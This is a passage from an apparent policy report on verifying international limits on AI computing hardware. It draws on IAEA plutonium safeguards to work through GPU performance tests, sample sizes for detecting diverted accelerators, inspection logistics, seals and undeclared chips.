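*HN* (2026), a web page about GPU prices, mixes dense and sparse speeds. Its column for 16-bit speed lists the dense figure for the H100, 989 trillion operations per second, but the sparse figure for the H200, 1,979 trillion. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article for data-center operators, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion, which makes its TPP 15,832. With the sparse figure, the TPP would be 31,664, well above the US limit.

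A chip's listed peak performance may leave out part of the chip. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger et al., 2026) lists the H100's peak for 64-bit arithmetic as 33.45 trillion operations per second. *Green 500* (Richart, Paolini et al., 2026) reports about 47 trillion per GPU, measured at the Swiss university EPFL on a standard 64-bit benchmark. The lower figure apparently omits the tensor cores, which specialize in multiplying matrices.

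Sustained speed also depends on how many chips work together. A healthy four-GPU server at EPFL running alone reached 47 trillion operations per second per GPU, but 80 servers working on one problem averaged 37 to 39 trillion per GPU. The H100s in both studies have 94 gigabytes of memory, so an operator who declared the more familiar 80 gigabytes would understate each chip's memory by 15 percent.

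A useful declaration of a chip's performance would specify the number format, whether the figure assumes dense or sparse arithmetic, which parts of the chip it covers, and whether it is a theoretical peak or a speed measured at a particular power limit.

### Fixed and adjustable limits

A manufacturer's limit is permanent if it is set in the fuses. If it is set in the firmware, the manufacturer can remove it by issuing new signed firmware, and someone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the firmware might be able to remove it too.

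Operators can also slow a chip with ordinary administrative commands and undo the change in seconds. They often have good reasons to slow it, such as saving energy. At EPFL, lowering the power limit from 700 to 500 watts per GPU reduced speed by only about 2 percent, while a limit of 350 watts reduced it by 26 percent. In later tests, a limit of 450 watts reduced speed by 11 percent and energy use by about 20 percent.

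Clock frequency varies widely in normal use, so an inspector who finds an H100 running slowly can't assume that someone is hiding something. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports average frequencies from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz across 286,212 H100s at full load. For one experiment, the researchers used administrator rights to hold some GPUs at 1,200 megahertz.

Power limits can even reverse the performance ranking of two chip models. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that the H100 slightly outperformed the H200 in 64-bit matrix arithmetic at the same power limit. The H200's memory draws more power, which leaves less for the processor. An inspector who ran only this test could mistake an H200 for a slightly weak H100.

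### Running a performance test

There is no standard procedure for inspectors, but computing centers run similar tests to find faulty hardware. An inspection version could have six steps:

1. Disconnect the server from the network and start it with the inspectors' own software.
2. Record the firmware version and remove any limits on power and clock frequency.
3. Bring the chips to a steady temperature, and measure power with an outside meter.
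4. Run a known calculation for at least ten minutes and check some of the answers.
5. Measure memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips.
6. Compare the results with those of a reference unit, a chip of known origin running the same software in the same type of server.

Inspectors can measure a chip's arithmetic speed by timing a known calculation, such as matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, or 8.8 trillion when n is 16,384. A chip that finishes in 12 milliseconds performs 733 trillion operations per second and could repeat the calculation 50,000 times in ten minutes. The inspectors should fill the matrices with random numbers, since multiplying zeros takes less power and might make the chip look faster.

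A short test can miss cooling problems. Richart and colleagues ran their benchmark 40 times in a row on each server, and some servers slowed down after two or three runs. The cause was defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the GPUs. All but one of the servers returned to normal after the vendor replaced the pads.

A GPU's position can also affect its speed. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) describes a cluster of H200s in which the GPUs at the rear ran hotter and slowed down. Ujeniya and colleagues found that hotter A100s were slower in an air-cooled cluster, but saw no such relationship among 384 water-cooled H100s. Inspectors should still record temperatures, because they can help explain a slow result.

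The H100 has built-in counters for operations, link traffic and power, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat. The counters were meant for debugging, and software reads them through the firmware, which could report false values. Inspectors are better off timing the calculation themselves.

Inspectors can test the links by sending data between each pair of GPUs in a server. *Guard* (2026), a system for finding slow machines in large training clusters, combines this with a test of each GPU's sustained speed. It found differences among GPUs that had passed the usual acceptance tests. Links within a server are the easiest to judge. Golden and colleagues found that large transfers over these links took almost the same time on every attempt, while some transfers between servers took up to ten times the average.

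Inspectors need the reference unit because real programs do not reach the theoretical peak speed on the datasheet, so correctly declared chips would fail a comparison with it. The reference unit and the inspected chips must also be set up the same way. NVIDIA reports that its partners' clusters often train models 8 to 12 percent more slowly than its own reference design with the same hardware.

### Variation among identical chips

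Two genuine chips of the same model rarely perform exactly alike. Manufacturing differences, temperature and automatic power management all contribute, according to *PACER* (2026), a study of GPU power management.

Several recent studies have measured the differences. Ujeniya and colleagues ran the same compiled programs on whole clusters in Erlangen, Germany, every two weeks. Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026), in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, ran 16-bit matrix multiplications before each of their jobs on two US supercomputers. Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs in Meta's data centers and repeated each calculation 1,000 times on a typical unit. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, measured how fast 128 L40 GPUs generated text.

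| Study | Chips | Variation in one chip over time | Variation among chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 304 A100s | Within 1% | Under 5% |
| Wei and colleagues | A100s with 80 GB | About 2.5% | 5% without outliers |
| Wei and colleagues | A100s with 40 GB | About 2.5% | 12% without outliers |
| Wei and colleagues | AMD MI250X | Up to 12% | Up to 15% |
| Golden and colleagues | Several NVIDIA models | 1.0–6.5% | 1.6–14% |
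| Wawdhane and colleagues | 128 L40s | Not given | Fastest 27.7% above slowest |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies ran different calculations and measured the spread in different ways. The text-generation result, for instance, reflects a whole program, not just matrix arithmetic. Still, in most of the studies NVIDIA's chips differed more from one another than a single chip did from day to day, while the MI250X was much less steady.

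Outliers are a bigger problem. When Wei and colleagues included them, they found differences of up to 28 percent among A100s of the same version. An honest operator of thousands of GPUs will probably own a few that look like a weaker model.

Memory bandwidth is far more uniform. In Erlangen it varied by less than 0.05 percent among 160 A100s, and the H100s and H200s were similarly consistent. The memory test does not push a GPU to its power limit, so the processor doesn't slow down. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes the same pattern in an earlier study of five clusters, where programs that did more arithmetic varied more in performance.

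### The smallest recognizable misstatement

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the smallest misstatement one test could reveal. If each spread covers the middle 90 percent of a normal distribution, a range about 3.3 standard deviations wide, a spread of 5 percent means a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. As with plutonium measurements, the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, and inspectors can be nearly sure of recognizing a difference of six.

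| Comparison | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Nearly sure to recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, uniform model (5% spread) | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Arithmetic speed, varied model (12% spread) | 3.6% | 11% | 22% |
| Same chip against its own earlier test (1% spread) | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Memory bandwidth (0.05% spread) | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The first two rows assume that inspectors know the chip model's average speed from testing many reference units. With a single reference unit, they would not know whether it was unusually fast or slow, and the 9 percent would rise to about 13 percent. The third row includes the error of both tests. It can help inspectors notice that someone has replaced a chip since the last inspection, but it cannot show that the original declaration was true.

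If a uniform model is 5 percent slower than declared, one test has about a 63 percent chance of triggering the alarm. Testing more chips would average out the differences among them, but not an error that affects every test, such as one caused by a program that suits the reference server better than the operator's.

For arithmetic speed, this test's precision is closer to that of the IAEA's neutron counter (1.1 percent uncertainty for clean plutonium oxide) than to that of its laboratories (about 0.17 percent). A chemist can often improve a result with a better instrument, but a better clock would not help here because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences among genuine chips. The memory test is more consistent than the laboratories' chemical analysis, though it only shows whether a chip matches the reference.

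A performance test has the practical advantage over destructive analysis that it covers the whole chip and leaves it intact. In destructive analysis, the chemist uses up a sample and has to assume that it represents the rest of the can.

### Lower bounds on capability

An operator that has overstated a chip's performance wants it to score high. Inspectors can let the staff improve the cooling, repair the server and repeat the test, because none of this will make a weak chip match a strong one. If the score stays far below the reference, the chip is either defective or not what the operator declared.

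When the chip is stronger than declared, the operator wants a low score and can easily produce one. In the earlier example of understatement, an operator declared an H100 at 600 trillion operations per second. Limiting the clock to about 1,110 megahertz would, in theory, reduce the chip to that speed. The inspectors would measure a speed consistent with the declaration, and the operator could remove the limit after they left.

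A speed test sets only a lower bound on a chip's capability, because a setting or something else may have slowed the chip during the test. An operator can use shielding to weaken the radiation that reaches a detector from plutonium, but cannot temporarily reduce the amount of plutonium in a sample that a chemist dissolves.

Using the inspectors' own software makes it harder to slow a chip deliberately, since that software can remove the ordinary limits on speed, but it may not remove a limit hidden in the firmware. Dividing the chip's measured speed by its clock frequency could help, because the result is the amount of work the chip does per cycle. An H100 running at 1,110 megahertz and a weaker chip with only 80 of the same processing blocks running at 1,830 megahertz would both have a theoretical speed of 600 trillion operations per second, but the H100 would do 65 percent more work per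 cycle. The inspectors would need a clock reading that the firmware could not falsify.

### Upper bounds from the design

An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the chip itself. Under the 2025 US rule, companies that manufacture or package chips can calculate a physical upper bound on the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors the production process can fit into each square millimeter. The true count may be much lower, but if the estimate is under 30 billion, the chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. At the H100's density of about 98 million transistors per square millimeter, 30 billion would occupy about 305 square millimeters.

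Inspectors could estimate a chip's maximum speed in a similar way. The H100 has a TPP of about 19.4 per square millimeter of die area. If inspectors assumed that no chip from the same production process exceeded that ratio, a small die would have a low upper bound. The bound would be too loose to be much use for a large die with disabled parts. For example, the H20 shares the H100's die, so its upper bound would be 15,824, nearly seven times its rated TPP of about 2,370.

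A device certificate can narrow the range of a chip's possible performance by linking the chip to a model with a known specification. That range then depends on the manufacturer's honesty and on whether the chip's performance limits are set in fuses or in firmware.

The independent laboratory tests that the United States requires for some chip exports face the same difficulty, because the exporter benefits from low figures. An H200 would need about 33 percent more arithmetic speed than its rating to exceed the limit of 21,000, so the margin is fairly large. But a chip whose firmware secretly limits its speed could pass even a carefully run speed test.

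Some parts of the rule would still suit an international agreement. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each batch and must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The rule covers only models already on sale in the United States, so the laboratory could also buy ordinary units for comparison. The requirement that the laboratory have its headquarters in the United States would not work in an agreement between rivals.

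### Laboratory examination

If a test in the data center leaves serious doubt, inspectors could take the chip to a laboratory, install it in their own server with known firmware and cooling, and repeat the measurements. This would remove the operator's settings, but not limits the manufacturer built in.

The next step would be to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. This destroys the chip, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against its design files as an open research problem. The manufacturer would also have to share those files, which are among its most valuable secrets. For models that share a die, the examiners would have to find and read the fuses as well.

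Because of the expense, inspectors would probably examine only a few chips of each model this way and rely on cheaper identity checks for the rest.

### Downtime and secrets

Operators will object to losing the use of their servers. Testing arithmetic, memory and links for ten minutes each and restarting the server twice would take perhaps an hour. The chips in a server can run the tests at the same time, as they do in Erlangen. Wawdhane and colleagues found that a fine-grained performance profile could keep GPUs out of service for hours, but they cut this to minutes by measuring only at the workloads where the running time jumps.

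Removing a server is more disruptive if it belongs to a large training run, because every step waits for the slowest GPU and removing one server can interrupt thousands of others. Inspectors could name the server they want and watch it until the run reaches a convenient stopping point. If the operator could offer another server instead, the sample would no longer be random.

Operators also have secrets to protect, since a working server may hold a company's model or its customers' data. They could clear the memory and remove the storage drives before the inspectors started their software. The test needs only random numbers, and the inspectors would leave with little more than speeds, temperatures and power readings.

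The operator may still worry that the inspectors' software contains spyware. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties jointly vet monitoring devices before attaching them to AI chips, and they could do the same with test programs. However, an operator who knows the program in advance could prepare firmware that detects it and slows the chip only during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Inspectors could make this harder by agreeing on the program beforehand but choosing the matrix sizes and order of calculations on the day of the inspection.

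## Sample sizes for a declared data center

Inspectors need a goal quantity before they can calculate how many chips to check, and no published proposal appears to set one for a data center. The IAEA could start from the amount of plutonium in a bomb. The nearest equivalents for computing power are thresholds that researchers chose for other purposes, which range from 16 to 100,000 chips.

### Choosing a goal quantity

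The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest threshold. It leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so 17 missing H100s could form an illegal cluster. Baker, by contrast, assumed that a serious violation would require using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Scher and Thiergart ask whether an agreement should monitor data centers above 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100), and conclude that nobody can settle this yet.

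The choice greatly affects the workload. The table applies the IAEA's formula to a site with 100,000 accelerators and a 95 percent chance of detection (β = 0.05).

| Missing accelerators to detect | Accelerators to check |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16,157 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 30 |

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offers a more principled method, which is to work backward from the training run that an agreement forbids. The smallest number of chips that could complete the run is

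H / (a × T)

where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip performs per day, and T is the number of days the violator can wait.

At the speed the draft treaty assumes for an H100, 1,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. 391 could do it in a month, and 33 in a year. Because a violator with fewer chips can run them for longer, a goal quantity for chips needs to specify a time period. A goal quantity for plutonium doesn't, because eight kilograms is enough for a bomb however long the bomb-maker takes.

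By this reasoning, a goal of 1,000 H100s is too high for the draft treaty but would suit a more permissive agreement. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, for example, 1,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach it, which would give inspectors more time to notice.

The limits of satellite detection are also a practical reason to set the goal well below 10,000 chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find hidden data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Going by Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 would draw only about 1.2 megawatts. If inspectors don't notice that 1,000 chips are missing from the declared site, satellites probably won't find them elsewhere.

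A thousand chips is a small number by the standards of leading AI developers. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that Google trained an early Gemini model on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or between 49,000 and 78,000 in all. But in five weeks, a diverter with 1,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's estimate of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty describes that model as near the state of the art in August 2025.

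The plan below uses an illustrative goal of 1,000, which is between the draft treaty's 17 and Baker's 10,000. No proposal recommends this figure.

### A goal that algorithms keep lowering

The significant quantity for plutonium has a lasting basis because physics determines the minimum amount needed for a bomb. No comparable minimum is known for the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability.

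Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would thus have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued and an agreement aimed to prevent the same ability each year, the goal quantity would have to fall just as fast. For the site with 100,000 accelerators, the sample would grow as follows:

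| Years after the agreement | Goal quantity, in H100s | Accelerators to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 334 | 893 |
| 2 | 112 | 2,640 |
| 3 | 38 | 7,581 |
| 4 | 13 | 20,582 |

After four years, inspectors would be checking a fifth of the site, and it might be simpler to read every chip remotely.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the training limits or the cluster threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and any council member can veto it. An agreement could use the same procedure for its goal quantity, though the IAEA has never needed one so fast.

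Hardware progress also complicates the goal. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and computing power per watt by about 1.6. An aging H100 therefore becomes less attractive to a commercial operator, but as algorithms improve, it becomes more useful to someone trying to reach a fixed level of AI capability. Inspectors could not drop old chips from the inventory just because the industry had switched to newer ones.

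Newer chips also raise the sample size, because a diverter needs fewer of them. If every chip at the site were three times as fast as an H100, 334 of them would supply the goal of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would have to check 893. A year of algorithmic progress would raise the sample size by the same amount.

The goal would not have to fall if an agreement concerned only the most capable models at any given time. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so a small diverted cluster might stay far behind them. For this reason, Shavit expects training runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples. This reasoning does not apply to an agreement like the draft treaty, which aims to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of ability, whether or not someone else is further ahead. Such an agreement has to slow algorithmic progress as well or accept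 ever larger samples.

### Missing accelerators at a site of 100,000

Suppose that a data center declares 100,000 H100s, all of the same model, in 12,500 servers of eight. With a goal of 1,000 and β = 0.05, a diverter has to remove 1,000 chips, so D = 1,000, and the formula gives

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299.1

Inspectors would check 300 accelerators, or 0.3 percent of those at the site. In the store of 200 plutonium cans, they had to measure 88, or 44 percent. The plutonium plan accepted a 10 percent chance of missing a diversion, and at that level the data center would need only 230 checks. The plutonium inspectors had to measure a larger share mainly because they were looking for only four empty cans, while a diversion at the data center would leave 1,000 accelerators missing.

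If the stock grew to a million accelerators and the goal stayed at 1,000, the sample would be 2,992. Ten sites of 100,000 would therefore need about 300 checks each. This would work whether the diverter took all 1,000 chips from one site or 100 from each. A diverter could realistically spread the diversion across sites. Scher and Thiergart describe how 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each could share a training run that needs 100,000, and suppose this might cost 30 percent more. Shavit worries that a government could make several companies contribute chips to one forbidden run, and suggests that international inspectors treat all chip owners as one large owner.

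Baker and colleagues propose this wider kind of sampling, with inspectors verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 of these, inspectors would have to check about 60,400. Shavit thinks that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 60 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. To detect the loss of 17 chips with the same probability, inspectors would have to check about 3.3 million. That would take about 3,300 inspectors, far more than any existing inspectorate has.

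The same count makes Baker's cost estimate look very cautious. With 20.2 million chips instead of the 2.5 billion Baker assumed, inspectors would have to examine about 4,650 a year, not 580,000, to have the same chance of detecting a violation involving 10,000 chips.

### Drawing servers instead of chips

Inspectors have to handle a whole server to reach one accelerator, so they might prefer to sample servers rather than individual chips. If the 1,000 diverted chips were taken as whole servers, 125 servers are missing (D = 125), and the formula gives a sample of 297 out of 12,500. If the diverter instead takes two chips from each affected server, 500 servers are defective, and a sample of 75 is enough.

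In the plutonium plan, inspectors needed fewer precise measurements because small thefts affected more cans. The smaller sample of servers works only if the diverter has to leave most of each server intact, and nothing forces the diverter to do so. A diverter can take all eight accelerators and leave the labeled case in the rack, where an inspector who reads only the label will pass it. If inspectors look inside only 75 servers, they have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one of the 125 empty cases, so they have to look inside all 297 servers in the sample.

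Drawing individual chips instead of whole servers would save almost no work. A random sample of 300 accelerators from this site would be spread over about 296 servers, and inspectors would have to open or restart each one. They may as well draw 297 servers and check all eight accelerators in each, for a total of 2,376. This would give them the planned 95 percent chance of detecting missing chips if whole servers had been emptied, and make detection almost certain if the missing chips were scattered.

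Inspectors learn much less about the site from eight chips in one server than from eight chips in different servers, because a diverter can empty a server completely. Drawing 38 whole servers would give inspectors 304 accelerators to check. That would be enough if the diverter took one chip from each of 1,000 servers. If the diverter instead emptied 125 servers, the sample would detect the diversion only about 32 percent of the time.

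### Substitutes and misstated speeds

The plutonium plan's saving in testing fails more seriously when the diverter replaces chips with slower ones. The table shows how many accelerators inspectors would have to test at the same site, assuming they recognize every defect in their sample.

| Falsification | False entries | Accelerators to test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or dummy chips | 1,000 | 300 |
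| Half-speed substitutes, counted as diverted chips | 1,000 | 300 |
| Half-speed substitutes, counted as net computing power | 2,000 | 150 |
| Speed misstated by 5%, for some chips only | 20,000 | 15 |
| Speed misstated by 5%, for the whole model | 100,000 | 1 |

Diverting each H100 takes one swap, so inspectors need 300 tests that can tell the substitute from the declared model. If only an expensive test can do this, they need 300 of those. The plutonium plan needed only 12 laboratory analyses, but for substituted chips the sample stays at 300 at every level.

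A sample of 150 is large enough only if the half-speed chips came from the diverter's hidden stock. If they were chips that anyone can buy, there might be only 1,000 swaps, and the chance of detection would be 78 percent instead of 95 percent. If the substitutes ran at 90 percent of the declared speed, wrongly assuming that they came from hidden stock would reduce the sample to 30 and the chance of detection to 26 percent. Unless inspectors know where the substitutes would come from, they should plan for a sample of 300.

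The saving does return for misstated speeds. If the operator understates some chips by 5 percent, hiding 1,000 H100s takes 20,000 false entries. One chip in five is then wrong, and 15 tests are enough. (The exact calculation gives 14.)

When the same wrong figure applies to every chip of a model, a single valid test could expose it. At this site, a 5 percent error would hide the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, five times the goal. An operator who wanted to hide only 1,000 could understate the figure by 1 percent, a difference that is much harder to measure.

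### Tests that miss some defects

A test may miss a defective chip. The IAEA often assumes that a quick yes-or-no check makes no errors, but some of its sample-size calculations allow for them. If a test detects a defective chip with probability p, its errors are independent from chip to chip, and the sample is a small part of the stock, inspectors can compensate by dividing the sample size by p. Errors shared across chips are worse, as they were for the plutonium cans. The table gives the number of tests needed to detect 1,000 substitutes among the 100,000 accelerators.

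| Chance of recognizing a substitute | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 97% | 309 | 388 |
| 90% | 333 | No sample is large enough |
| 50% | 599 | No sample is large enough |

Many ways of fooling a test on one chip would also work on others. An operator who can make one H800 pass for an H100 can probably do the same with every H800, so inspectors would do better to add a second kind of test than to repeat the first on more chips.

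Shavit's sampling formula includes an allowance of this kind. His inspectors look for chips that are where they should be but took part in a forbidden training run. The chips' firmware would save a record of the model in memory at random times, on average once every ten days. Over 30 days, a chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one record. The formula multiplies this chance by the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, so the chance plays the same role as p. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 771 samples a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations, and 24,300 for a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

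Speed measurements need a larger allowance because genuine chips differ in speed. For a fairly uniform chip model, one test detects a 5 percent misstatement about 63 percent of the time, so scattered misstatements require 24 tests instead of 15. If a misstatement affects the whole model, four tests have a 98 percent chance of detecting it at least once.

Inspectors would have to average their results to detect a 1 percent misstatement across the whole model. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percent between chips, the average of 49 tests has a standard error of about 0.21 percent, and an alarm set at three times this error would detect the misstatement 95 percent of the time. As with a single speed test, this assumes that inspectors know the model's true average, that no error affects all the tests, and that the operator has not slowed the chips.

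### One inspection visit

One plan for the site can combine these numbers. Inspectors draw 297 servers at random. In each, they read the labels, start the server with their own software, and check the certificates of all eight accelerators, which should establish both identity and model. They also run a performance test on 49 of these servers, chosen at random. Finally, they remove one accelerator from each of three servers and send the three accelerators to a laboratory.

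A sample of three chips has only a 3 percent chance of including one of 1,000 substitutes. The laboratory work is meant to check features that should be the same in every chip of the model, such as the design or the manufacturer's built-in limits.

Nobody has carried out such a visit, so the times below are estimates. They assume that inspectors work in pairs, that a pair spends 10 minutes on each server, that the server is offline for 30 minutes, and that the performance test doubles both times. They also assume that a pair needs an hour to remove an accelerator and that the operator needs a day to return the server to use.

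| Step | Servers | Time for one pair | Server downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and model | 297 | 50 hours | 149 hours |
| Performance test (extra time) | 49 | 8 hours | 25 hours |
| Removing accelerators for the laboratory | 3 | 3 hours | 72 hours |
| Total | 297 | 61 hours | About 245 hours |

Four pairs working seven hours a day would finish in a little over two days. With half a day to reconcile the register and a day to follow up mismatches, the visit would take about four days, or 32 inspector-days. A physical inventory at a large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors one to two weeks. The estimate could easily be too low. It assumes each inspector checks about nine servers a day, while Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips a year is about four or five per working day. But his inspectors would also examine each chip for tampering, and a yearly average has to include travel and reports.

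Inspectors would need the day for mismatches even at an honest site. If they came just before the next quarterly register was due, two or three of the 2,376 accelerators would have been replaced since the last one, at the rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite. The 49 performance tests would also have about a 12 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a higher chance if the site had a few unusually slow chips.

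Inspectors should name each server only when a pair of inspectors is ready to examine it. If they handed over the full list on the first morning, an operator with a second site nearby would have two days to bring back any chips it had moved from those servers.

The plan's main weakness is that it relies on certificates to identify substitutes. If an operator had copied the keys of 1,000 H100s into cheaper chips and filled 125 servers with them, only the performance test could expose them, and 49 tests would have a 39 percent chance of doing so. Running the test on all 297 servers would restore the 95 percent chance, if the test could tell the two models apart. The extra tests would take the four pairs about a day and a half, which seems worth it at a first inspection, when nobody has yet established that the chips are genuine.

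### Disruption and repeat visits

The direct loss of computing time would be tiny. Taking eight-chip servers offline for a total of 245 hours would lose 1,960 accelerator-hours, about what the whole site delivers in 70 seconds.

The indirect loss could be hundreds of times larger if the servers belong to a large training run. Baker's cost estimate assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If examining each of the 297 servers had the same effect, the loss would be 29,700 chip-days, equivalent to shutting the whole site for about seven hours, or less than 0.1 percent of its yearly output. The operator could reduce the loss by keeping spare servers to replace the chosen ones.

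Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, instead of visiting, the US government could ask chip owners to send in randomly chosen chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. They argue that this would add only a small fraction to the number of chips data centers already replace. That may be true for a few requests, but not for a sample large enough to meet the goal here. A site with 100,000 accelerators would normally replace about 450 a year, and 300 requests would increase this by two-thirds. Staff would also have to take apart nearly 300 servers, so a visit looks less disruptive for a site of this size.

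Inspectors could spread the work over a year by drawing 75 servers each quarter. Each visit would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one of 125 empty servers, and all four together would have a 95 percent chance if the servers stayed empty throughout. But an operator who removed 1,000 H100s the day after a visit would have three months before the next one, and could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Inspecting 297 servers every month would take about 384 inspector-days a year, or nearly two full-time inspectors for a single site, and might still catch the removal too late to stop the run. The draft treaty would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, rather than relying on periodic visits alone.

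## Assumptions that fail in data centers

Checking 297 servers gives a 95 percent chance of detection only if the declared list is complete, the servers stay where they are, inspectors can reach any server they choose, and the test results are genuine. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same assumptions, and over the decades governments have given them legal rights and equipment to support those assumptions. Inspectors of data centers have little of either yet. Counting chips also can't reveal whether an operator is misusing them in place.

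### Chips that are not on the list

A random sample can only contain items from the operator's declared inventory. If an operator kept 1,000 undeclared H100s in another building, inspectors could test all 100,000 accelerators at the declared site and find nothing wrong.

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspections before 1991 had not revealed any undeclared material or activities. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access throughout the country, and they found uranium enrichment work, experiments in extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and a weapon design. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that the agency had no procedure for finding a program without obvious links to declared sites. It could in principle have demanded a special inspection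 elsewhere in Iraq, but it did not know where to look.

The IAEA then began to distinguish between a correct declaration, in which every entry is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Sampling tests only whether a declaration is correct. In 1993 the agency started a reform called Programme 93+2. Some measures, including unannounced inspections and swabbing surfaces at declared sites for traces of nuclear material, needed no new legal authority. For the rest, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol declares much more, such as its nuclear research, manufacturing and exports, and lets inspectors visit places beyond its declared facilities. By 2020, 136 states had a protocol in force.

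The agency then began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its report for 2004 introduced the "state-level concept", in which analysts work out the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a bomb. In one path from the IAEA's glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. The agency plans its inspections to detect steps like these.

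In 2012 several states objected that the IAEA had not explained the concept properly or asked its board to approve it. Some feared it would lead to politically motivated conclusions. The IAEA replied in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that checking nuclear accounts would remain at the core of safeguards. The agency aims for credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

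A chip agreement would need its own version of the Additional Protocol from the start, because many chips are already hard to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. According to the survey, investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 1,000 times the illustrative goal quantity of 1,000 chips. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings.

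Hidden chips leave weaker traces than hidden nuclear work. Handling nuclear material can leave tiny particles on walls and equipment that a laboratory can analyze long afterwards. A data center mostly gives off heat, and satellites can miss one with fewer than about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment looks ordinary. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

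Electricity records have the same limit. A hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, and millions of businesses use a similar amount. Hidden chips would become even harder to find if better algorithms kept lowering the goal quantity.

Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, but inspectors would still have to find chips sold before the agreement. They could use the IAEA's path analysis and compare a country's chip imports with its declared stock, electricity use and data-center construction. The objection about political bias would probably be stronger here, because much of the evidence against a rival would come from intelligence agencies.

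### Chips that move

Inspectors can count an item twice if an operator moves it between sites. The IAEA calls this "borrowing", and one of its defenses is to inspect several facilities at the same time. Between visits, it uses seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", meaning it can show that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors last checked it.

A seal joins two parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. The IAEA uses passive seals, which have unique markings, and active seals, which have a battery and record each opening. It treats the container as part of the sealing system, because a good seal is useless if there is another way in. Servers have removable panels to make repairs easy. Baker and colleagues list the design of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem.

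Repairs would also break many seals. Staff at the site with 100,000 accelerators would open more than one server a day just to replace failed accelerators, and would open others to repair fans, memory and network cards. Someone would have to check and reseal each server, and inspectors could not come every time. Nuclear safeguards provide a partial precedent, since some states allow facility operators to attach the IAEA's electronic seals to items they are shipping. Data center staff could reseal the servers if the seal recorded the time and inspectors later checked a sample of the repaired servers.

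Seals would work best on spare servers in storage, which nobody needs to open for months. Seals would have made the dummy-server scheme harder if someone had tested the servers before sealing them.

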